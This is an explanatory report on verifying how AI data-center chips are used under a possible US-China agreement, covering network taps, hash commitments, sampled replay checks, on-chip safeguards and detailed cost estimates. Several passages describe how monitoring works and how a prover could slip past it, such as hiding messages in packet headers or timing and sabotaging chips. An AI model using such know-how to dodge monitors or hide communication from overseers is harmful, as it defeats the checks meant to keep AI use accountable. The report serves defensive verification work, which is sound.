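# The cost of verifying how AI computing hardware is used: monitoring devices, random sampling and checks after the fact

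## What is being checked, who checks it, and with what equipment?

AI compute verification is a set of proposed methods for checking how a data center's owner uses its AI chips. The usual setting is an agreement between rival states that limits how each develops or uses AI. One party, the prover, owns and runs the chips and makes claims about their use. The other party, the verifier, does not trust the prover and checks those claims. If the United States and China signed such an agreement, each government would be the prover for its own data centers and the verifier for its rival's.

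One possible rule would allow a data center to run only approved models, meaning those that have passed an agreed set of safety tests. The prover claims that every answer leaving the building came from an approved model. A visitor walking between the cabinets could not tell whether this was true, because a machine running a forbidden model looks like any other. An inspector with full access to the files could tell, but no prover would allow it, because the same machines hold the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and much of what an AI company is worth) and customers' private messages. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that people remember what they have seen, whereas programmers can write code that retains and transmits only what the job requires. The designs therefore aim to let the verifier learn only whether the prover followed the rule.

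Naci Cankaya sets out one such design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft offered for others to correct. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for international limits on AI development. The design assumes that the prover may be a government secretly breaking the rules together with all its domestic companies, and that the verifier may be a government trying to steal weights, code and training data under cover of inspection. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, the hardest violation to catch. A system able to detect that could also detect unapproved models and hidden training. The verifier can learn little about compliance with rules on how models are used from totals, such as the amount of computing that went into a model,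 so Cankaya wants records detailed enough to identify each run of a model.

Nobody has yet settled which rules the equipment would help verify. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, gives three candidates in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*: that certain hardware does no training, that the deployed model is the one that passed its tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo asks companies and governments which claims matter most, since some tools suit only one of them.

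*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organization RAND, divides verification into two tasks. The verifier must confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or in secret ones. Monitoring devices help only in data centers the verifier knows about. For secret ones, the paper lists whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies among the possible sources of evidence.

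### Chips, racks, pods and the cables between them

An AI chip is a processor designed for the large matrix calculations that AI models require. Manufacturers mount several chips, commonly eight, in a server, which is a single computer with its own network connections. A rack is a cabinet of AI chips, and some recent designs hold 72. A pod is a group of servers or racks that work as one unit, often with a few hundred chips in total. A data center contains many pods, and the largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which excludes small users.

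AI chips are used for training, which computes new model weights, and inference, which runs a finished model to produce outputs. The model reads and writes text in word fragments called tokens, and each run of the model over its input is called a forward pass. The same chips can do either kind of work, so a rule that permits inference but forbids training needs checking.

Training a model and serving it to users also produce different network traffic. Edge traffic, or north-south traffic, passes between a monitored unit and the outside world. Internal traffic, or east-west traffic, passes between chips, racks and storage inside the data center. In a chat service, prompts enter and answers leave at the edge, where both are easy to record. A training run may occupy a pod for weeks while most of its data moves internally.

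Cankaya proposes monitoring traffic at the edge. Internal cables carry far more data, so they cost more to monitor, and they are also sensitive to delay. The cables between chips mostly carry tensors, which are arrays of intermediate numbers that mean little without the tokens that produced them. Edge traffic contains the tokens directly, but they are mixed with administrators' logins, file transfers and other customers' traffic.

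In Cankaya's design, the prover and verifier negotiate how large each monitored unit should be. The choice affects both cost and evidence. A boundary around a whole pod has fewer cables crossing it per chip than boundaries around each server, but the recording devices don't capture what the servers in that pod send one another.

### Taps, commitments, challenges and replay

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable so that someone can record or fingerprint it. On optical fiber, the copying needs no electronics. The simplest kind of splitter consists of two fibers whose glass cores are fused together so that the light continues down both, and either party can inspect the joint under a microscope. A small processor behind the splitter turns the copied traffic into hashes.

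A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work out unknown data from a well-made hash. When two parties distrust each other, the prover can give the verifier the hash of a record without revealing the record, and any later change to the record can be detected. A hash used in this way is called a commitment.

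Cankaya keeps the tap as simple as possible to give attackers less to work with. It hashes groups of network packets without interpreting them, so one hash may cover half of one conversation and the start of another. To make the hashes usable, the prover writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which request or file. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because a later check can compare it with the data. The prover may worry that the tap could leak secrets, so a second splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover then recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sends nothing else.

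In a challenge, the verifier demands that the prover produce the data behind a chosen commitment. The data goes into an evaluation environment rather than to the verifier. This environment is a sealed set of computers that releases only an agreed verdict. Cankaya places it inside the prover's own facility, while Harack describes a neutral data center that both sides oversee jointly. The main test is replay, in which the computers run the declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded output.

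Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarize a contract. The request enters a monitored pod over an edge cable, and the summary leaves over the same cable. The tap copies the traffic in both directions, hashes it along with everything else on the cable at that moment, and sends the hashes to both parties, who store them with their time of arrival. The prover keeps the request and the summary, and records in its manifest which hashes cover them and which model wrote the summary. Most requests are not checked any further. But some weeks later the verifier may draw these hashes at random and issue a challenge. The prover must then load the stored traffic into the evaluation environment, together with the model and the settings needed to repeat the computation. Computers belonging to each side check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the model on the contract, compare the result with the summary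 the user received, and screen the exchange for forbidden uses. If they find no problem, the verifier learns only that these hashes passed.

### Recording, storing and evaluating

This procedure costs money in three places, and the costs grow for different reasons.

Recording requires splitters, taps and people to install them. The taps must keep up with the full speed of the cable at all times, so the cost depends on the number and speed of the cables crossing the boundary, regardless of how often the verifier issues a challenge.

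The prover needs most of the storage. Hashes take up little space because a common type is 32 bytes long, however large the data behind it. The data needs more space because the prover must be able to produce any part of it for as long as the verifier may still ask. Cankaya allows the prover to regenerate traffic on demand instead of storing it, provided the regenerated version is bit-for-bit identical to the original.

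Evaluation again needs AI chips and a secure place to put them. Replaying everything would mean doing the data center's work a second time, but here the parties can choose how much hardware to buy by setting the sampling rate, the share of recorded work that the verifier checks.

Recording can therefore be complete while evaluation covers only a sample. Cankaya's principle is "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". Tax audits work in a similar way. The auditor reads very few of a business's receipts, but the business has to keep all of them in order because it cannot predict which ones the auditor will ask for. If suspicion arises later, the verifier can challenge more of the stored records or examine them with better software than existed when they were captured, but it cannot recover traffic that no tap recorded. Cankaya expects even sparse sampling to involve millions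 of workloads a day.

"Complete" here refers only to the cables that have taps. Cankaya assumes that the prover has no other way to communicate with the monitored pod, and relies on guards, sensors and physical inspection to ensure this.

### The political setting in 2026

Interest in these designs grew after July 28, 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, who later numbered more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination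 to pace automated research*. Verification matters here because no company can credibly slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), the laboratories want neutral, government-backed arrangements that can confirm a slowdown is taking place and bind every company at once.

The most specific follow-up is still only a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP recommended that a US government center for AI standards and an industry consortium build verification prototypes, hardware testbeds and eventually a fully verifiable data center. It also recommended using talks with China to prepare verification measures.

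Those talks now exist, though their agenda is narrower. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents. Analysts interviewed by VOA thought a system for notifying each other of incidents was possible but comprehensive governance was not (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

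The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither report mentions any arrangement for checking compliance with the agreement or what either country's AI chips compute.

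Other measures called verification or oversight check different things. Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States to install a tool that confirms the identity and location of its chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, but a chip in its authorized building can still run a forbidden model. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and giving them continuing access to training. The analyst Poe Zhao notes in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that US regulation does not require this. Zhao adds that Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms, but that no Chinese rule gives outside evaluators a continuing place in a laboratory.

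The equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies were still unbuilt or had not been through serious attack testing. Amodo is now building a pilot with taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) is a survey published on December 1 by a self-described non-expert. It concludes that a treaty to pause training, if agreed today, would probably require shutting data centers down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it, and that working verification tools would allow the data centers to be switched back on.

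## Why must checking cost far less than the hardware?

Designers of verification equipment have published rough limits on its price as a share of the price of the hardware it monitors. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya asks that taps cost less than 5 percent of the price of the computing hardware, including installation, and ideally less than 1 percent. In the later system overview, Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept a retrofit that costs less than 10 percent, though the ideal is still less than 1 percent. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest limits that depend on politics: 1 to 2 percent in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulation requires the equipment, and 20 percent if it has high-level support.

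All of these numbers are judgments. Petrie and Aarne call theirs a rough guess, and Cankaya gives no calculation behind the 5 or the 10. Cankaya wrote both of the other documents, so their agreement on 1 percent adds little support for that figure.

A large surcharge for checking would put a firm at a disadvantage against any firm outside the agreement, because companies compete on the price of computing. Checking may also have to be affordable at small data centers. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make the pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to train large models across many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. An agreement would then have to cover small data centers as well as the largest ones, and guards or an evaluation environment take up a larger share of a small site's budget. Exempting weaker hardware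 would reduce the number of sites to check, but it would leave some AI work unregulated.

Speed is another reason to keep the cost low. Cankaya wants to install the equipment within weeks or months of an agreement, using parts that factories already make in quantity. The best power-line filters, designed to stop secrets from leaking out through electrical wiring, are instead made in small numbers and assembled and tested mostly by hand. This makes parts like these both expensive and slow to obtain.

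Finally, the equipment must not slow down the work customers pay for. A chatbot typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so users would not notice a short delay at the edge of the data center. Delays on the internal cables are more serious because the chips constantly wait for one another's results.

### One percent in dollars

Cankaya uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Colossus 1, a data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $9.3 billion. Cankaya values a pod of 256 Nvidia H100 chips at about $10 million. The sums below are the published limits applied to these two prices.

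| Limit | Who proposes it | One pod ($10 million) | Colossus 1 ($9.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Cankaya's ideal; low end of Petrie and Aarne's typical range | $100,000 | $93 million |
| 5% | Cankaya's ceiling for taps; Petrie and Aarne, if regulation requires it | $500,000 | $465 million |
| 10% | Cankaya's ceiling for the retrofit | $1 million | $930 million |
| 20% | Petrie and Aarne, with high-level support | $2 million | $1.86 billion |

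The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, so checks that cost 1 percent as much would cost billions of dollars a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, spends roughly 100 to 200 million euros a year on safeguards worldwide. One percent of the cost of the Colossus 1 data center alone is of the same order of magnitude.

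The comparison is loose because the nuclear budget recurs every year, while the percentages apply to a single purchase. Spreading the purchase over the chips' useful life makes the two figures easier to compare. Petrie and Aarne, using Epoch AI's data, estimate that a new generation of chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the previous one in the most advanced AI work. Over that period, 1 percent of the cost of Colossus 1 comes to between $24 million and $34 million a year. Half a dozen data centers of that size would provide about as much money each year as the world spends on nuclear safeguards through the agency, so a 1 percent limit would still pay for a large inspection system.

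### Why recording can be so much cheaper than computing

The main reason is that far less data leaves a machine than moves inside it. A model may use billions of weights to choose a single token, but only the token goes to the customer.

Cankaya estimates the output of a pod of 32 servers, with 6 reading prompts and 26 writing answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that each of its answer-writing servers produced about 14,800 tokens a second, so 26 would produce about 385,000. With its labels and identifiers, each token takes up about 250 bytes, so the pod would send out about 96 megabytes a second, or 0.77 gigabits. A cheap 10-gigabit network card could handle this with more than 90 percent of its capacity to spare.

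Split across 256 chips, this is about 375 kilobytes a second per chip. Petrie and Aarne put the capacity of an H100's links to neighboring chips at 900 gigabytes a second, 2.4 million times as much. The chip's memory can move about 3 terabytes a second, 8 million times the 375 kilobytes.

These ratios cover only the answers to customers, and Cankaya lists what edge traffic actually consists of as an open question. The estimated cost of edge taps is only about 0.01 percent of the data center's price, even allowing for a hundred times as much traffic as the answers alone. The advantage is smaller for training, which involves heavy internal traffic. Cankaya estimates 0.3 to 0.5 percent for taps on the storage network and 0.2 to 1.5 percent for taps on the optical links between chips, so a system with both might cost more than the 1 percent ideal.

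Fingerprinting is also much simpler than running a model, because a hash applies the same short procedure to every piece of data. In a rough estimate for encryption, which is similar work, Petrie and Aarne assumed 75 operations per byte. At that rate, processing the 375 kilobytes that leave each chip every second would take about one seventy-millionth of the operations an H100 can perform.

By the same arithmetic, the advantage disappears quickly closer to the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything that passes between an H100 and the rest of its server would take about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power. Encrypting traffic between neighboring chips would take about 3 percent, and traffic between the chip and its memory about 11 percent. The last estimate is above Cankaya's 10 percent ceiling, though dedicated circuits might encrypt more efficiently.

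Evaluation can stay cheap because it is done later and only on a sample. Cankaya points out that no customers are waiting for answers from the evaluation environment, and suggests that it could be as small as three racks. The number of checks needed for a given level of confidence does not grow with the size of the data center, so evaluation takes a smaller share of the budget at larger sites.

### Safeguards inside the chip

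Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEG, is a proposal to put the checking much closer to the computation. A small trusted processor would accompany each AI chip or group of chips, inside an enclosure designed to reveal tampering. In the version Petrie and Aarne propose for the strongest guarantees, data entering and leaving the chip passes through this processor, so the processor could stop a forbidden computation, whereas a passive tap can only record the traffic.

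The extra processor need not be large. Petrie and Aarne would like it to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take about half a percent of the chip's power. They budget $10 million to $100 million for an outside team to develop a working system. The upper figure is only about 1 percent of the price of Colossus 1, although it covers development, not manufacturing a device for every server.

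Time is a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add the processor to all leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total from the day the manufacturer starts work. If Nvidia had started when their report appeared in April 2025, the process would have lasted until about the beginning of 2029 even on the shortest estimate. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027.

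In a faster proposed route, an outside team would replace the network card in each server with one that contains the trusted processor. Deployment might take two to four years if the card proves easy to integrate. Otherwise, deployment has to wait for the chip designers.

Harack and colleagues think that developers could design, build and deploy devices outside the chip after perhaps "several months of focused efforts". This is the most optimistic figure, but they also say that nobody has yet answered how much a network-based scheme would cost at scale or how long it would take, and they expect verification of data center rules to become possible within a few years. The estimate of months seems to be for the equipment, and the estimate of years for a system that rival governments would accept.

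A built-in safeguard also requires both governments to trust the company that made the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, see an advantage in how few companies design and manufacture advanced chips, since rules for a few suppliers can cover most of the hardware. But most of these companies are in countries allied with the United States, which gives China an obvious reason to distrust their safeguards. Harack and colleagues add that Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei might both have to take part, and that inspectors cannot check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

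Cankaya is even more pessimistic. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon, without altering the chip's visible layout. The change would be very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

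External devices also contain chips, so they do not remove this problem. They make it more manageable because they can be simple enough for each side to build its own and compare the outputs. Harack and colleagues note that the two sides could also manufacture some of the devices together in older factories, since monitoring devices do not need the most advanced production methods.

Confidential computing is a cheaper option that uses features already on some AI chips. It encrypts data while a chip works on it and produces a signed statement of which software is running. Harack and colleagues think it could be rolled out quickly because the hardware is already there. But Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its version could resist sophisticated physical tampering, and Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust a commercial vendor to resist pressure from its own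 government. For an agreement in the next year or two, external devices seem like the better choice, mainly because they depend less on any one chip maker.

### What the purchase price leaves out

The percentages in the table measure what equipment costs to buy or install. They are a poor guide to what it costs to operate.

An active tap receives all the traffic on a cable and sends it on, so a broken one can cut a pod off from its customers. Cankaya estimates that a pod earns $100,000 a day, assuming 50 billion output tokens at $2 per million. The throughput calculation in the same research note gives about 33 billion tokens a day, which would earn about $67,000. An outage would cost as much as the pod's entire 1 percent budget after about a day at the higher figure, or a day and a half at the lower one. Cankaya expects redundant hardware to make such failures rare, and data center networks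 already have to be very reliable, but no long-running deployment supports that expectation yet.

Small losses of speed add up in the same way. If monitoring reduced this pod's output by 1 percent, the lost revenue would be about $243,000 a year on the lower estimate, or 2.4 percent of the pod's purchase price. The calculation assumes that the pod is always busy and sells every token, so it overstates the loss for a machine with spare capacity.

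Some checks deliberately interrupt work. To prove that a pod holds no hidden data, the verifier can have the pod's memory filled with random numbers and then test whether they are all there. Cankaya estimates that this interrupts work for tens of minutes for working memory and for hours for the drives inside the servers. A half-hour wipe every week would take up 0.3 percent of the pod's time.

Guards and inspectors also add to the cost of verification, and their cost depends more on the number of sites than on the price of the chips inside them. Repairs add to the work because AI chips fail often, and Harack and colleagues warn that an inspector might have to be present whenever a technician replaces one. They call for research into how much this would reduce efficiency. A tap that costs 0.01 percent as much as the data center could therefore be a small part of the total cost of verification.

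The targets also don't account for what verification is worth. Cankaya concedes that to avert catastrophic risks such as losing control of AI, "it would be sensible to pay huge costs". High costs could also make sense for chip owners. If a pause on training meant shutting data centers down, as David's survey predicts, even a 20 percent surcharge would be well worth paying for an owner whose chips could then run again.

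Verification might also bring commercial benefits that offset its cost. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments that can monitor how chips are used might have less need to restrict chip exports, which would give chip makers more customers. They caution that governments would probably need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls.

So 1 percent is hard to defend as an upper limit on spending. It makes more sense as a target for equipment that companies might install voluntarily before a treaty exists. A low price also leaves room for duplication. By Cankaya's estimate, three independent sets of edge taps, each from a different supply chain, would together cost about 0.03 percent as much as the data center. In a crisis, governments might readily accept Petrie and Aarne's 20 percent, but the extra money would do little to shorten the years it takes to replace a generation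 of chips.

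## What do monitoring devices cost beside the racks they watch?

The tap prices in this section all come from one research note by Cankaya, who multiplied component prices by the number of components and divided the total by the price of the data center. Mauricio Baker, lead author of the RAND-led working paper, contributed to the note, and Amodo's engineers commented on it, so agreement from either would not count as an independent estimate. The arithmetic is simple enough to redo, and some results change with the assumptions.

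### The price of a pod and of a rack

Colossus 1 cost about $9.3 billion and holds 200,000 chips, which comes to $46,500 per chip. At that price a pod of 256 chips costs $11.9 million, which Cankaya rounds to $12 million. The $12 million figure is higher than the $10 million Cankaya gives elsewhere for the same pod because it includes a share of the land, buildings, power supply and cooling. Cankaya assumes these make up a third of a site's cost, which would leave about $8 million for the pod's computing equipment.

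The percentages below are shares of the $12 million figure. Monitoring's share of the cost of the computing equipment alone is 1.5 times as high.

Nvidia's newer systems treat a whole rack as one unit. The GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips with copper cables, and a successor, the Rubin NVL72, has the same number. At Colossus 1's price per chip, 72 chips would cost about $3.35 million, including their share of the building. One percent of that is about $33,500, and 1 percent of the cost of a pod, on the same basis, is $120,000. Colossus 1's price is a stand-in for the market price of newer chips, which probably cost more. If they do, a tap of a given price would take a smaller share of the budget than these figures suggest.

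### Taps at the edge

The answers leaving one pod come to about 0.77 gigabits a second, as the previous section explained. Colossus 1 has enough chips for about 780 pods, which together would send out about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for everything else that crosses the edge, which gives 60 terabits a second. That would fill 150 links of 400 gigabits a second each.

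Each link needs one processor and two transceivers, the plug-in parts that convert light into electrical signals and back. It needs two because this kind of tap receives the traffic and then sends it on. The processor is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after it leaves the factory. Cankaya allows $5,000 for each FPGA and $450 for each transceiver:

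- 150 FPGAs at $5,000 cost $750,000.
- 300 transceivers at $450 cost $135,000.
- The total is $885,000, or 0.0095 percent of $9.3 billion.

This works out at $4.43 per AI chip, or about $1,100 per pod.

The processor has capacity to spare. One copy of a circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash function, can process about 34 gigabits a second. Twelve copies can keep up with a 400-gigabit link and take up about 13 percent of a mid-range FPGA that sells for around $4,000. Reading the packet headers takes another 5 to 10 percent. Cankaya puts complete commercial hardware of this kind at under $10,000 a unit. At $10,000 for each of the 150 links, the devices would cost $1.5 million, or 0.016 percent of the cost of the site.

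The factor of 100 is a guess, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. Cankaya tested a small image generator and found that it produced about 300 times as much data per chip-hour as a language model. If that figure counts only the bare text, at about four bytes a token, a site that only generated images would send out about five times as much data as one that streamed text with 250 bytes of packaging per token. The parts would reach 1 percent of the site's cost only if edge traffic were about 10,500 times the volume of the answers, or 8 terabits a second from every pod.

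### A gateway that also cleans the traffic

The prover can hide messages in edge traffic even if all of it is recorded. Network packets carry headers, which work like address labels, and some header fields hold arbitrary numbers that the prover could replace with a code. The prover could also signal through the timing of packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that removes both opportunities before it hashes the traffic.

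The gateway sits just inside the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic. It overwrites the arbitrary header fields, evens out the timing, hashes each packet's contents and forwards the packet. It does the same to outgoing traffic.

The new header numbers must be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess them may be able to hijack a connection. They must also come from a source that neither party controls, since whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol. Each party's device commits to a number before either device reveals its own, so neither party can adjust its number after seeing the other's. The two numbers together determine the random values that the gateway uses.

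As with the simple tap, a splitter lets the prover see everything that goes to the verifier, so this design doesn't need a processor that both parties trust.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts adding comparatively little. They don't give a dollar figure, but five engineers paid $250,000 a year would cost $625,000 for six months, which is less than the parts for Colossus 1's edge taps. A device that can withstand attack by a government would cost more to develop, since specialists would have to try to break it.

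Cleaning headers may also require more devices than recording alone. The gateway must store the numbers it has substituted in each open connection, and a single gateway for a large site would need a very large memory. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest spreading the work over smaller devices, perhaps one per pod. A $10,000 device for each of Colossus 1's roughly 780 pods would cost $7.8 million in total, or 0.08 percent of the cost of the site. That is almost nine times the estimate for simple edge taps, but still well within a 1 percent budget.

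The engineering is less settled than the price. The most advanced such device that Cankaya knows of is a commercial network switch that researchers at Rice University reprogrammed. Nobody has yet built one with FPGAs, which Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require. It is also unclear how the gateway should raise an alarm when the two parties' processors disagree, because either party might tamper with the alarm.

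### Taps on storage traffic

Storage traffic passes between the AI chips and the drives that hold models, training data and saved copies of partly trained models. A verifier with a record of this traffic can check which models a pod loaded and which data it read. The pod that Cankaya uses for the estimate has 128 storage ports, each running at 200 gigabits a second. Together they could carry 25.6 terabits a second, so an edge tap would be far too slow.

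The ports are mostly idle. DeepSeek's documentation for its own file system shows short bursts of about 40 gigabytes a second and an average of about 3. Cankaya assumes storage links run at 6 percent of their capacity on average, and budgets for processors that can handle 12 percent, or about 3 terabits a second per pod. Several pods would share the processors, so one pod's burst could use capacity the others left free.

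Cankaya gives two ranges for the cost, 0.3 to 0.5 percent and 0.6 to 0.75 percent. The parts show where the difference comes from:

- Three to six FPGAs cost $15,000 to $30,000.
- Optical receivers cost about $20,000, or $30,000 if the builder uses 64 ordinary transceivers instead.
- If the existing fiber is unsuitable for splitters, 64 replacement transceivers at $585 each add about $37,000.

Without replacements, the total is $35,000 to $60,000 per pod, which matches the lower range. With replacements and the cheaper receivers, it is $72,000 to $87,000, or 0.6 to 0.73 percent. Cankaya gives the higher range for pods that need no replacements, but this looks like a slip in the note, because the parts only add up to that much with replacements included. With the more expensive receivers, the upper end would be $97,000, or 0.8 percent.

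The number of processors in the pod estimate is also somewhat optimistic. It assumes that each FPGA handles between 500 gigabits and 1 terabit a second, whereas the edge estimate assumes 400 gigabits. At 400 gigabits a second, a pod would need eight FPGAs, and the most expensive version would cost $107,000, or 0.9 percent of the pod's cost.

Sharing processors among pods matters much more. Without sharing, each pod would need 64 processors to record its storage links at full capacity, and these alone would cost $320,000, or 2.7 percent of the pod's cost. The prover therefore has to agree not to saturate all the storage links at the same time. Cankaya considers this a minor scheduling constraint, and the taps could check that the prover respects it.

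### Sampling the light between pods

When a training run spans several pods, the pods keep exchanging gradients, the corrections each pod calculates for the model's weights. Cankaya estimates that the links from one pod to the others can carry 204.8 terabits a second, counting both directions, or about 266,000 times the volume of the answers the pod sends to customers. Hashing or storing all of this traffic would be impractical, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link but recording only a sample.

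Splitters on all 256 links divert a little of the light to an optical circuit switch, which redirects light from one fiber to another without converting it into electrical signals. The switch connects one randomly chosen link at a time to an FPGA that captures and hashes part of the traffic. Because the prover cannot tell which link will be chosen next, it cannot safely hide forbidden traffic on any of them.

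Cankaya estimates that a 256-way switch might cost $10,000 to $15,000, extrapolating from the retail price of a 64-way switch, about $5,000. The FPGA adds $5,000, and splitters and other parts bring the total to about $25,000 per pod, or 0.2 percent of the pod's cost.

For that price the verifier records 20 gigabits a second, or about 0.01 percent of the traffic. Selecting one link in 256 reduces the traffic to 0.4 percent, so the FPGA would keep only a few percent of what passes through that link. The sample can be this small because each piece is distinctive. One gradient may reflect an entire batch of training examples, and someone who replays the declared training can check whether the recorded gradient matches.

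The $25,000 does not include storage for the samples. The prover can store its edge traffic and produce it on demand, but storing all the traffic between pods is infeasible, and recreating the exact bits later is difficult. Cankaya suggests the taps might store the sampled data themselves. At 20 gigabits a second, that would amount to about 220 terabytes per pod per day. The parties could delete samples after checking them, so the storage cost would depend on how quickly they did the checks.

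#### How much light can a link spare?

A splitter takes light away from the working link. Engineers give each connection a link budget, which accounts for all the power the light gains or loses along the way (Crook and Carpenter, *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules*, a white paper from the fiber manufacturer Corning). If a splitter uses up what remains of the budget, the connection fails.

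The most light that one common type of 400-gigabit link can lose and still work may be as low as 46 percent, depending on how much its connectors reflect. Four ordinary connectors lose about 28 percent. A commercial splitter that diverts 30 percent of the light to the monitor typically causes a loss of around 2 decibels on the working link, according to NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP*. Together, the connectors and splitter would lose about 54 percent of the light, which exceeds that 46 percent limit. Cankaya therefore proposes diverting only 5 or 10 percent. With a 10 percent splitter, the total loss would be about 39 percent.

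The monitor then receives a very faint signal. At current speeds, a sensitive receiver can probably read it without an amplifier, but the next generation of links will probably need amplifiers, which cost hundreds to thousands of dollars for each link read at the same time. Amodo is testing whether passive splitting works at these speeds under realistic conditions. The prices for storage taps and taps between pods assume that it does.

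Links inside a pod have even less light to spare. Many short links use multimode fiber, a cheaper type with a wide core. Cankaya finds that splitters would work on these links only if they diverted 5 percent of the light and the cables ran directly from one machine to the next. Otherwise the owner would have to replace the transceivers and fiber with single-mode equipment, the type already common on longer links. Cankaya estimates that this adds about 0.1 percent to the cost of the site if the buyer orders it from the start and about 1 percent as a retrofit. The retrofit probably explains most of the gap between 0.2 percent for taps between pods and 1.5 percent for taps deeper inside them.

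The table puts the estimates side by side. The totals include the edge, storage and the links between pods, but nothing inside the pod.

| Tapped traffic | Parts per pod | Share of $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Edge, with 100 times the expected traffic | $1,100 | 0.01% |
| Storage, on suitable fiber | $35,000 to $60,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Storage, with new transceivers | $72,000 to $97,000 | 0.6% to 0.8% |
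| Between pods, sampled | $25,000 | 0.2% |
| All three, on suitable fiber | $61,000 to $86,000 | 0.5% to 0.7% |
| All three, with new storage transceivers | $98,000 to $123,000 | 0.8% to 1.0% |

As a share of the computing equipment alone, the last row would be 1.2 to 1.5 percent.

### Why copper links are hard to tap

The newest racks send most of their internal traffic over copper, which is cheaper than fiber for fast connections of up to 3 to 5 meters. The copper links in a GB200 NVL72 can move 130 terabytes a second, about five times the capacity of all the links that connect a 256-chip pod to other pods.

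These copper cables have no equivalent of the glass splitter. The fastest links carry 224 gigabits a second on each lane, and the signal can lose up to 45 decibels on the way, which leaves about one part in 30,000 of its power. Recovering the data takes a specialized chip that corrects for the distortion. A tap would have to read the signal, copy it and send a fresh version onward without slowing the AI chips.

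Cankaya describes two ways to do this. The first is to redesign the switch chip at the center of the rack, which already handles the data in digital form, and add an output for a monitor. This would cause no delay and take up little space on the chip, but only the switch's manufacturer could do it. The second is to insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up and repeats a weakened signal. Current retimers delay the signal by about 60 nanoseconds each time it passes through, and their makers would have to add an output for the copied data. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and complex, with at least a year of preparation before manufacturing begins, but does not estimate a price.

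This matters more as racks grow. Nvidia plans a system with 576 chips joined by copper, and Cankaya thinks it could train a model comparable to today's most advanced within a single rack. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 of its own AI chips, so an entire training run could happen without any traffic crossing a tap between pods. These pods use fiber, but light travels in both directions along the same strand, and the optical parts that separate them already use up much of the link budget.

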